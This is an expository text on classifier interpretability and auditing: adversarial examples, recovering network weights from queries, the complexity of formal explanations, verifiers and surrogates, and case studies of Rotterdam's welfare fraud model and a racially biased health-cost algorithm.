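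With three classes, even the probabilities can be misleading. When two classes tie for first place in a symmetrical version of the same model, sensitivity peaks at the boundary if each has a probability above about 37.9%. If each has less, so that the third class is nearly as likely, sensitivity reaches a local minimum there. A small network that Panahi and colleagues trained on simulated data matched the theory. Looking for high sensitivity can therefore miss a boundary where all three classes are almost equally likely.

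### Adversarial examples: defects or hidden features?

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would still put it in its original class, but the classifier puts it in another. Geometrically, it lies just across the boundary from an ordinary image. The distances Paiton and colleagues measured show that such points exist very near almost every image they tested. These distances don't show why training leaves the boundary so close to the images when the classifier gets about 95% of unaltered images right.

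Many researchers treated these examples as defects of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from real patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people don't perceive. A feature in this argument is any function f that turns an image into a number, and it can be a pattern spread over the whole picture. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out their definitions. A feature is useful if it correlates strongly with the label y. Its robust usefulness is

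E [ min f(x + δ) × y ], taken over all changes δ no larger than ε,

which is the correlation that survives the worst small change to each image x. A useful feature that loses its correlation in this way is non-robust.

A feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in cat pictures average 0.51 and those in dog pictures 0.49, with independent random variation of about 0.2 in each number. Any single number is then a poor guide to whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. But the variation mostly cancels out when all the numbers are averaged, so a rule that labels a picture "cat" when its average is above 0.5 would be right about 99.7% of the time. Lowering every number by 0.02, about five brightness steps, would give a typical cat picture the average of a dog picture, and the rule would label it "dog" even though a person would still see a cat.

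Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by altering images slightly so that a trained network put them in a different class, and then recording that class as the label. To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried some information that helps a network classify real cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the companion experiment, in which the same researchers removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the result were less vulnerable to adversarial alterations but less accurate on natural images.

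Several researchers replied. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of patterns that people use. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the new network's 88% accuracy, a substantial share that still leaves most of it unexplained. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier and no property of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the comments had refined their understanding and shown where they needed to be more explicit.

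Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-images experiment and got the same result. They then checked whether an adversarial example for one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If it did, it probably exploited a pattern in the data; otherwise, it probably exploited a bug in that one network.

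Many of the smallest changes that caused a misclassification were bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. The bugs were also easier to undo. After a random flip, crop or similar adjustment of the kind used in training, about 86% of a set of examples chosen to affect only one network went back to the correct class, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and changes that use patterns in the data as the ends of a spectrum.

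They also weakened the companion experiment's evidence by showing that its supposedly cleaned images still contained non-robust features. Against changes of one standard size, a network trained on these images was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a network trained adversarially.

Retraining the network from a different random start will probably remove a mistake caused by a bug in one set of weights, though new mistakes may appear elsewhere. A mistake caused by a predictive pattern in the data will tend to come back every time. In that case no part of the network is broken, and the mistake indicates a fault only if somebody required the classifier to rely on patterns that people can recognise.

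It is less clear how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* cites experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones and look like noise only when isolated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called features, because they help networks trained on labelled images but are of little use under other kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap and interfere.

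These effects also occur without deliberate tampering. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images are full of such features, so a network may read some images correctly by using patterns that no doctor could point to. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist small changes, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard ones. Some everyday errors may therefore come from the same kind of features that produce many of a network's correct answers.

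## Can the sorting rule be recovered from outside or written out in full?

Measurements of a boundary cover only the points that were tested. Recording the classifier's answer to every possible case would cover the rest, but this is practical only when there are few features. With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion possible cases (2^30), and a computer that tested a million a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 315 there are about 7 × 10^94, and the same computer would need about 2 × 10^81 years. Features with many possible values, such as balance or the brightness of a pixel, push the number higher. A classifier with 315 features can therefore be tested only on a sample of its possible cases.

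### What an auditor can learn by asking

An auditor who can submit cases and see the answers, but can't open the classifier, can still answer some questions well. They can change a case slightly and see whether its class changes, or switch one feature in a thousand cases and average the effect on the score. They can also estimate error rates. If 3,000 cases drawn at random contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate among such cases is below about one in a thousand.

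Rare combinations are much harder to find. If a classifier behaves oddly only when 20 particular yes/no features take particular values, and all combinations are equally common, a test of 100,000 random cases has about a 9% chance of including even one such case. Averages can also hide a feature's effect. In the earlier example of a class that applies when exactly one of two features is present, switching either feature has an average effect of zero.

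Test results also don't logically determine how a classifier sorts untested cases. After a million tests of a classifier with 30 yes/no features, more than a billion cases remain, and either class for each of them would be consistent with the results. To infer anything about those cases, the auditor has to assume something about the form of the rule. If the auditor can assume that the bank flags everyone with a balance above a single cut-off between $1 and $4,096, they can halve the range with each test and find the cut-off to the nearest dollar in 12 tests. Without that assumption, they would have to test every balance, because the bank might treat $1,204 as a special case.

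### What a network's answers reveal about its weights

With a strong enough assumption, the answers determine the whole rule. If the auditor knows that the credit card rule is linear in balance and student status, and the bank reports exact scores, the auditor can work out the constant and both weights from three customers' scores.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that something similar is often possible for neural networks, though many people in the field had assumed that the tangled effect of each weight on the output ruled it out. Their argument uses the places where a ReLU switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, these places form a flat surface, and the equation of that surface contains the unit's weights. For a unit in a later layer, the surface bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier unit, and the size of the bend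 depends on the weight between the two units. The full arrangement of surfaces therefore determines the number of layers, the number of units and the weights of the hidden layers.

Two ambiguities always remain. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any answers. Doubling a unit's constant and all the weights into it, while halving the weights out of it, doesn't change any answers either.

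The proof also assumes that neighbouring pieces of the input space have different formulas and that the surfaces of any two connected units cross. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks. These networks were small, with ten units in most layers. The method fails if the owner adds noise to the answers.

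When the surfaces don't cross, a weight may be impossible to determine. In the six-ReLU network from the previous section, the connection from unit c to unit d has a weight of −1, but c is on only when y is negative, and d is always off there. Changing that weight to 0 or −100 would not change any of the network's answers. The answers alone therefore can't show whether c is connected to d at all, and someone reading the weights might explain a connection that has no effect. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls the question of whether a function determines its weights important for interpreting and comparing trained networks.

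Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a range of weight settings that the network's answers determine completely, apart from reordering and scaling. They also found networks whose weights can vary without changing any answer, even though no unit can be removed. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) presents results suggesting that this freedom becomes more likely as networks get deeper, and less likely as the number of inputs and the width of the layers grow together. Mathematicians have classified all the possibilities for networks with one hidden layer, but *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that no general description is known for networks with more than one.

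Even a perfect recovery produces only a copy of the network. An auditor can test this copy as much as they like without the owner's permission, but they are in the same position as the statistician who had all of the bank's million weights and still couldn't explain a decision to a customer.

### Two precise kinds of explanation

One way to get from a copy to an explanation is to define exactly what we want to know and have a computer work it out. Suppose a bank flags any customer with at least two of the following: a late payment, a high balance and a new account. A customer with a late payment, a high balance and an old account would be flagged.

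A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the class, whatever values the other features take. The late payment and the high balance together form a sufficient reason here, because the bank would flag this customer even if the account were new. The late payment alone is not sufficient, because the bank wouldn't flag a customer with a late payment, a low balance and an old account.

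A minimum change is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the class. For this customer it is one, because changing either the late payment or the high balance is enough.

If all three things are true of a customer, the minimum change is two, and each of the three pairs is an equally small sufficient reason. Reporting only one pair would be arbitrary, as with the words in the spam email. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that the number of smallest sufficient reasons for one decision can grow almost as fast as the number of possible cases. If a rule flags anyone with at least 15 of 30 features, there are 155,117,520 smallest sufficient reasons for flagging a person with all 30.

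### How hard the explanations are to compute

For a linear model, we can check whether a proposed reason is sufficient with one calculation. We set every feature outside the reason to the value that counts most against the decision, and the reason is sufficient if the decision stays the same. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and fix them in that order until the reason passes this check.

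In a decision tree, a minimum change is easier to find than a smallest sufficient reason. You can find a minimum change by checking each end point of the tree that gives the other class, counting how many of the customer's features would have to change to reach it, and taking the lowest count. A smallest sufficient reason has to block the routes to all of those end points at once. Each feature may block several routes, so the smallest combination that blocks them all can be hard to find even when every route is easy to read.

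Neural networks are harder still because they can implement any logical circuit. When x and y are 0 or 1, a ReLU that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not x", and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as "x and y". Checking whether any values of the free features would change a network's decision can therefore be as hard as checking whether any input satisfies an arbitrary logical formula, the standard example of a problem with no known fast method.

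The table gives the results that *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves for yes/no features. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no method finds solutions quickly for every model unless P = NP. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample instead. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

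| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the cases in a class when some features are fixed | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every task is at least as hard for networks as for trees or linear models, but neither trees nor linear models are the easier of the two on every task. The last row also makes linear models look worse than they are, since a fast method can estimate their counts to any desired accuracy. On standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks. Under a further assumption about how hard certain problems are, minimum changes are harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights don't have too many digits.

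Requiring features to give the class a probability of at least, say, 75%, rather than certainty, makes some tasks harder, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose a bank approves everyone except people who have a debt and no job. An applicant with a debt and a job gets approved. If all combinations are equally common, the chance of approval is 75% when we know nothing about a person, 50% when we know about the debt, and 100% when we also know about the job. A method that tries to drop each feature once can therefore keep one it doesn't need. If it tries to drop the job first, it can't, because the debt alone gives only 50%. It then drops the debt, because the job alone gives 100%, and ends with the job as the reason, even though the 75% standard is met without knowing any features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe earlier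 work showing that finding a reason with no unnecessary features is NP-hard under this looser standard, even for decision trees.

They also found that questions about the classifier as a whole can be easier than questions about one person. For any classifier that gives its answers quickly, including networks and boosted trees, a computer can quickly find a set of features that fixes the class with the required average probability over a given dataset, and from which nothing can be dropped. It can do this by removing features one at a time, because fixing another feature never lowers the average probability. For a single decision, no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed factor of the smallest reason, unless P = NP. An institution can therefore find out which features its system relies on more easily than a customer can find the shortest reason for a refusal. But the institution's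 answer is an average over its dataset and may not hold for that customer.

### Writing out every piece

A ReLU network is linear within each piece of the input space, so in principle we could write out the whole rule as a list of pieces and formulas. But Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the pieces is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a piece. We can quickly tell whether such a network has more than one piece, but this becomes NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. Under standard assumptions, there is therefore no fast general test for whether a network computes a single linear formula. Under standard assumptions, there is also no fast way to estimate the number of pieces to within an exponential factor.

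Even when the pieces are easy to count, the list of their formulas can be too long for anyone to read. With ten features and one layer of 100 ReLUs, there can be about 19 trillion pieces. A simple equation gives that number if the surfaces where the units switch have no special alignment. The hard cases to count are those where the surfaces line up.

### What solvers manage in practice

These worst-case hardness results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* lists its focus on worst cases as one of its limitations.

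A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim, such as "every image in this set gets the class 'ship'", and tries either to prove the claim or to find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million weights.

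Verifiers may not match their 94% success rate on the full range of questions people might ask. Many of the problems concern tiny sets of inputs, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by at most one brightness step in each number. Others concern networks with only a few inputs. The mix also isn't representative, because some contributors removed the easy problems and all the problems had to fit within time limits.

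To get a better idea of how often verification fails, one contributor tested 10,000 images on each of six image networks, all trained to make proofs of this kind possible. The verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. The network with the highest share had the same basic design as one with 6.6%, but wider layers.

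The competition also shows why a failed search for counterexamples proves little. The makers of one set of problems included counterexamples that are deliberately hard for standard search methods to find. An auditor who relied on those methods could easily conclude that there were none.

Verifiers can also produce sufficient reasons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, start with all the pixels of an image and try to release them one at a time. The verifier checks whether changes to the released pixels could alter the class, and if they could, the program puts the latest pixel back into the reason. To save time, the program first merges units that behave alike into a smaller network, whose outputs are ranges wide enough to include those of the original. Any reason sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original. If the ranges are too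 wide to show whether the class could change, the program splits some merged units and tries again.

On average this took about two minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small photograph and nearly three hours for a traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues compared the results with two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient reasons by sampling, without proving that they are sufficient. Anchors was usually much faster, but its reasons were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the signs. SIS did worse on all three.

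The proofs also have limits. They let the released pixels vary only within a set distance of their original values, so they don't guarantee the same result for every value those pixels could take. No single pixel can be dropped from a finished reason, but releasing the pixels in a different order might have produced another reason, perhaps a smaller one. The reasons are also long, with those for digits still containing an average of 204 of the 784 pixels when the researchers stopped the program after 100 seconds. A person can be sure that those pixels are enough for the network to classify the image as a 9 and still not know what about them matters.

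*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) greatly reduces the number of proofs needed, but only for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. According to the paper, verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For small and medium-sized networks, exact answers about a single decision are often possible despite worst-case hardness, but the obstacles to writing out the whole rule remain.

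### Approximating the whole rule

If the exact rule is too long to write out, a shorter approximation might be enough. A global surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that imitates a classifier across all cases. An analyst collects a set of cases, records the class the classifier gives each one, and trains the simple model on those classes instead of the true ones. If the simple model is a tree, each path from top to bottom gives an if–then rule, and listing these rules is one form of rule extraction.

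The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test cases on which the surrogate g and the classifier f agree:

fidelity = (number of cases x with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases).

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the true classes. A surrogate should copy the classifier's mistakes.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be nearly useless when one class is rare. At the 20% threshold, the credit card classifier in the first section flagged 430 of 10,000 customers. A surrogate with the single rule "never flag anyone" agrees with the classifier on the other 9,570, so its fidelity is 95.7%. But it disagrees with the classifier on every flagged customer, and those customers are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

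Measuring fidelity separately for flagged customers would expose that surrogate, since it would score 0%. A surrogate can also fail more subtly. Of the 430 flagged customers, 235 did not default. A surrogate that matched the classifier perfectly except for not flagging those 235 would have an overall fidelity of 97.65%, but anyone who relied on it would conclude that the classifier never flags a customer who goes on to pay. Surrogates tend to lose such unusual behaviour because a small tree can represent only the main patterns, and a larger tree, which could include more exceptions, is harder to read.

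A surrogate that matches the classifier on every test case can still explain it wrongly. If two features are identical in all the data, the surrogate may use one while the classifier uses the other.

A verifier can sometimes prove how closely a surrogate matches a network, instead of estimating the match from a sample. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of problems involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft and a surrogate made of several linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. The task is to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula for every input in the region, which would rule out larger hidden exceptions there. But this network has only four inputs. For a classifier with hundreds of features, fidelity is normally still an average over a sample, so anyone disputing a decision should at least check that the surrogate gives the same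 answer as the classifier in their own case.

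## Why can an error not be traced to a line of code or a single variable?

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to an instruction. If a payroll program underpays an employee, for example, the programmer can run it again with the same details and check each intermediate result to find the first one that is wrong. If the cause is a line that divides annual pay by 13 instead of 12, correcting that line fixes the payslip.

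Even a very expensive bug can have a definite location. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Some bugs are also easy to detect by running the program twice on the same input. In 2021 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the municipality of Nissewaard had stopped using a welfare algorithm after reviewers found, among other problems, that it gave different results for the same input.

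A learned rule can give a wrong answer even though every instruction runs as its programmers intended. The credit card rule from the first section flags a student who has a balance of $2,100 and goes on to pay, because the sum comes to about 0.66, which is above zero. Lowering the constant by 0.66 would spare this student, but it would also raise everyone's cut-off by about $115, and the bank would miss every defaulter whose balance fell between the old and new cut-offs.

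Systems built around a classifier also contain ordinary bugs. Sculley and colleagues at Google estimate that machine learning code may make up 5% or less of a mature system, while the rest moves and prepares data. But training adapts to whatever data it gets, including data that a bug has distorted. Suppose a bug halves every balance before training. The weight on balance then doubles, and the scores are the same as they would be without the bug. If a programmer later fixes the bug without retraining the model, the fix causes errors. For example, the estimated probability of default for a non-student who owes $1,000 jumps from under 1% to over 67%.

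### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues call this kind of dependence entanglement, and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding or removing a feature can change the weights on all the others. In the credit card model, for example, adding balance changed the weight on student. Changing the distribution of a feature's values, the choice of training cases or the settings of the training procedure can also change the weights.

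A small example shows how far a weight can move. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.6, both in units of one standard deviation, and the best-fitting score is 0.3 × A + 0.5 × B. If the designers delete B and refit the model by least squares, which minimises the squared errors, the weight on A becomes

0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The weight on A has doubled, although nobody changed A. It now also reflects the part of B that A can predict.

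Boosted trees are entangled in another way, because each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. If someone deletes the fortieth tree, the later trees still correct a sum of predictions that included it. Sculley and colleagues add that when a system combines several models, improving one can make the whole system less accurate, because its remaining errors may coincide more often with those of the other models.

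Regularly retraining a model without each feature in turn is a good way to find features that add little, but a poor way to find the one behind an error. If two features carry the same information, removing either one changes little because the model still gets that information from the other. Both then look harmless, even if together they cause the error.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

Entanglement matters more when a model has hundreds of features and affects people's income. Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, and between 2017 and 2021 it used a classifier to help decide whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. *Methodology*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. In practice, it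 investigated about 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. Small errors led to cuts, demands for repayment or the loss of all benefits.

The journalists first got the source code, which for this kind of system contains the instructions for fitting a model but not the resulting rule. After further negotiation, the city gave them the trained model file. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says they could do only a partial audit without the training data. The city refused to release these data but accidentally included them in a file of charts. The data described 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated but lacked the labels recording what investigators had found.

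The model has 315 variables and 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, so there are at most 4,500 questions, few enough to print and read. The variables include a person's age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of their last relationship and the number of emails they had sent to the city. Another 54 come from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Each question is clear, and none is wrong in the way that dividing by 13 is.

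An error is hard to trace to a single variable because the effect of one answer depends on the others. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, explains that a decision tree can send men and women down different branches, with different questions on each. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

### Changing one variable for everyone

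To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. They scored both and compared each person's two scores. They also compared the actual men and women in the data. A person was flagged if their score was above the cut-off for the top tenth of the training data.

The comparison of actual groups tests whether

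P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0),

where d = 1 means that the model flags a person and G is the group. The comparison of altered copies tests whether

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c),

where C stands for the person's other characteristics, which stay the same.

Lighthouse Reports ran both tests for all 315 variables, but often could not change one variable alone. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the linked variables together. For variables with thousands of possible values, such as days at the current address, they tried a few values from 0 to 1,000.

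The two tests often gave different answers:

| Comparison | Actual groups | Same people, with the characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | women's average score 0.01 higher | women's average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of flags, relative to their share of the data | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Language requirement not passed, compared with passed | almost 2 times as likely to be flagged | more than 1.5 times as likely |

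Gender by itself has about twice the effect that comparing actual men and women suggests. Other differences between men and women, perhaps in language skills, partly cancel it out. When the journalists also ran the tests on artificial data with similar patterns, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although changing a person's gender to female still raised the score. An auditor who looked only at flag rates in those data would have missed this effect.

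The model often flags parents, but mostly because of other characteristics they tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The effects of some characteristics also depend on others. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without, so gender has no single effect on the score.

About 20 of the model's variables concern language. When the journalists set these variables to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set them to strong Dutch. This effect would be easy to miss in the city's own ranking of variables by importance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of that ranking. Age scores 100, while the three language variables in that part score about 15, 4 and 4 and rank 11th, 44th and 49th.

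One language variable has a numerical code for each of 265 languages. About half the people in the data have the code "0", and the model flags them disproportionately often. The city told the journalists that it did not know what "0" meant. The journalists had the model, the data and the name of the variable, but still could not find out what it measured.

The Pulitzer Center also shows how several changes together can turn a person into a suspect. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk and anyone above 27,000 may face investigation. Changing his sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959, which brings the rank to 28,717.

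That is 1,717 places past the line, and each of the four steps is larger than that. If the steps simply added up, undoing any one of them would take the woman off the list, so picking one as the reason would be as arbitrary as picking one word in the spam email. The size of each step also depends on the changes already made, so a different order could give different numbers. The ranks themselves are estimates, because the journalists simulated the 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city gave them.

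### Where the faults lay

Several of the faults were in the training data. Age was by far the most important variable, and younger people got higher scores. But only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Even if those 52 had been a random sample and half had broken the rules, the true share of rule-breakers in their age group could have been from about 36% to 64%. The trees then divided this small group further by other characteristics. The downward trend among older people is based on many more cases, so the shortage mainly makes the scores of the youngest less reliable.

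The city's method of choosing people to investigate was another problem. It selected some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a category it was checking in full, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose 20% of both men and women break the rules. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It then checks 1,000 women whom neighbours have reported and, because the tips are often right, finds 500. A model trained on these cases will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Every label and every line of code is correct, and a test on more cases chosen in the same way would show the same pattern.

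Nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected, because the city declined to give details of how it selected the people in the training data. But the selection clearly overrepresented people who had broken the rules. They made up about half of the training data, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients.

The label also recorded both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes on a form as "fraud". Rotterdam itself attributes many violations to a rule that recipients must immediately report small changes in their circumstances, through a process that many of them do not understand. A model trained on this label may pick out people who struggle with paperwork, and the city would then investigate them as possible cheats.

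One fault could be traced to a specific step in the program. In the field for caseworkers' general observations about a person, the system turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Correcting this would still require retraining the model, because the trees were fitted to the ones and zeros.

The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city never ran the script, and its handbook for data scientists did not mention it. The city did run similar tests, which showed that some groups were over-represented among the highest scores. It removed some variables but kept using the model until 2021. The fault lay in how people used the system, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the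 trees.

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges limits to its tests. Without the labels, the journalists could show what raised a person's score but not which flags were wrong, or whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. If some groups break the rules more often than others, a model that works as intended will flag them more often. Some of the altered profiles were unrealistic, such as someone over 60 with a very young child, and the model may treat such combinations oddly. The cut-off came from the training data, where scores were higher than in the city as a whole. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

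Many of the flags must have been wrong. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than selecting people at random. If that means the violation rate among flagged people was 1.5 times the 21% rate in the random sample, about 32% of them had broken a rule and about two-thirds had not. But without the labels, nobody outside the city could tell which of the faults described above caused which mistakes.

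### A label that measures the wrong thing

Researchers in the United States had more complete data and traced a bias to one decision. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial model that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They had its inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored higher than 97% of patients. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

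The bias came from the label, a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which the developers used as a stand-in for the need for care. The model did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But for the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce how much care Black patients receive. A model that predicts their costs accurately will therefore underestimate their needs, and checking its scores only against its labels will not reveal the error.

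The researchers tested this explanation by training three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
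| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost and health, without changing the features or the training procedure. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original label. The new label reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

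Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases caused by labels can be fixed. Their method also shows how to locate a fault in a learned rule despite entanglement. They changed one decision, the choice of label, then retrained the model and measured the result. Every weight may have changed, but they did not have to explain the weights to find the fault. They needed a measure of health separate from the label, because the comparison with cost had revealed no problem. The journalists in Rotterdam could not run a similar experiment, because they had no labels to retrain the model with.

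### Why deleting a variable leaves its proxies

The American model did not include race, and Rotterdam's did not include ethnicity or place of birth. But Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authorities' system for checking childcare benefit claims used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims got no information about why a score was high, but anyone with the list of risk factors could have identified nationality as the variable.

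A proxy is harder to identify, and it can become stronger when designers delete the variable it stands for. In the earlier example, suppose B is a sensitive characteristic and A is an ordinary feature correlated with it. Deleting B raised the weight on A from 0.3 to 0.6, and the extra 0.3 is the part of B's influence that A can replace. In a model with hundreds of features, that influence can be spread across dozens of them, each with a small share that looks harmless.

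Rotterdam removed several sensitive variables in 2021. Van Schie and colleagues list gender and three language variables among them. The city kept others, including the number of children and "age at first childbirth", the mother's age minus that of her oldest child. If the city filled in this field only for mothers, any value would identify a woman.

Language had less obvious proxies. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers often expected people who had not passed the language requirement to take longest to find a job. People with poor Dutch were also less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude". In the journalists' example of a migrant worker, leaving such fields blank slightly raised the score. An empty comment field was therefore a weak proxy for language skill, which is itself a proxy for ethnic origin.

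Designers could also delete the proxies, but many features correlate with ethnic origin to some degree, and some of them may help predict violations for other reasons. Rotterdam pointed out that some of its residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy, but it still concluded that the language variables were unacceptable because they were proxies for a migrant background.

Leaving out a sensitive characteristic also makes its effects harder to measure. The journalists could switch everyone's gender because the data recorded it. They had to use language as a substitute for ethnicity, which the data did not record, and the city refused to provide a breakdown of its welfare recipients by migration background.

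### Could better documentation have located the faults?

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the model's biases before using the model. They compare its list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated single mothers and migrants with suspicion. The variables include language courses, past relationships and the age at which a woman had her first child, and they match that history closely enough to raise concern. Van Schie and colleagues add that this kind of analysis is easy to do in advance, while statistical tests like the journalists' are often difficult before a system is in use.

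The record partly supports them. In April 2021, almost two years before the journalists published their tests, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. Other faults would also have been easy to see in well-documented data. A count by age would have revealed the shortage of young people, and a note of why the city investigated each person would have shown how many cases came from tips.

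A list of variables can also mislead, because it doesn't show how each one affects the score. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the people the model flagged, though a reader of the list might expect any migrant language to raise the score. Whether a person was single made little difference, but the length of their current or last relationship did matter. A blank comment field would raise a migrant worker's score. Documentation can help people decide where to look for faults, but they still have to run the model to find out which suspicions are right and how large the effects are.

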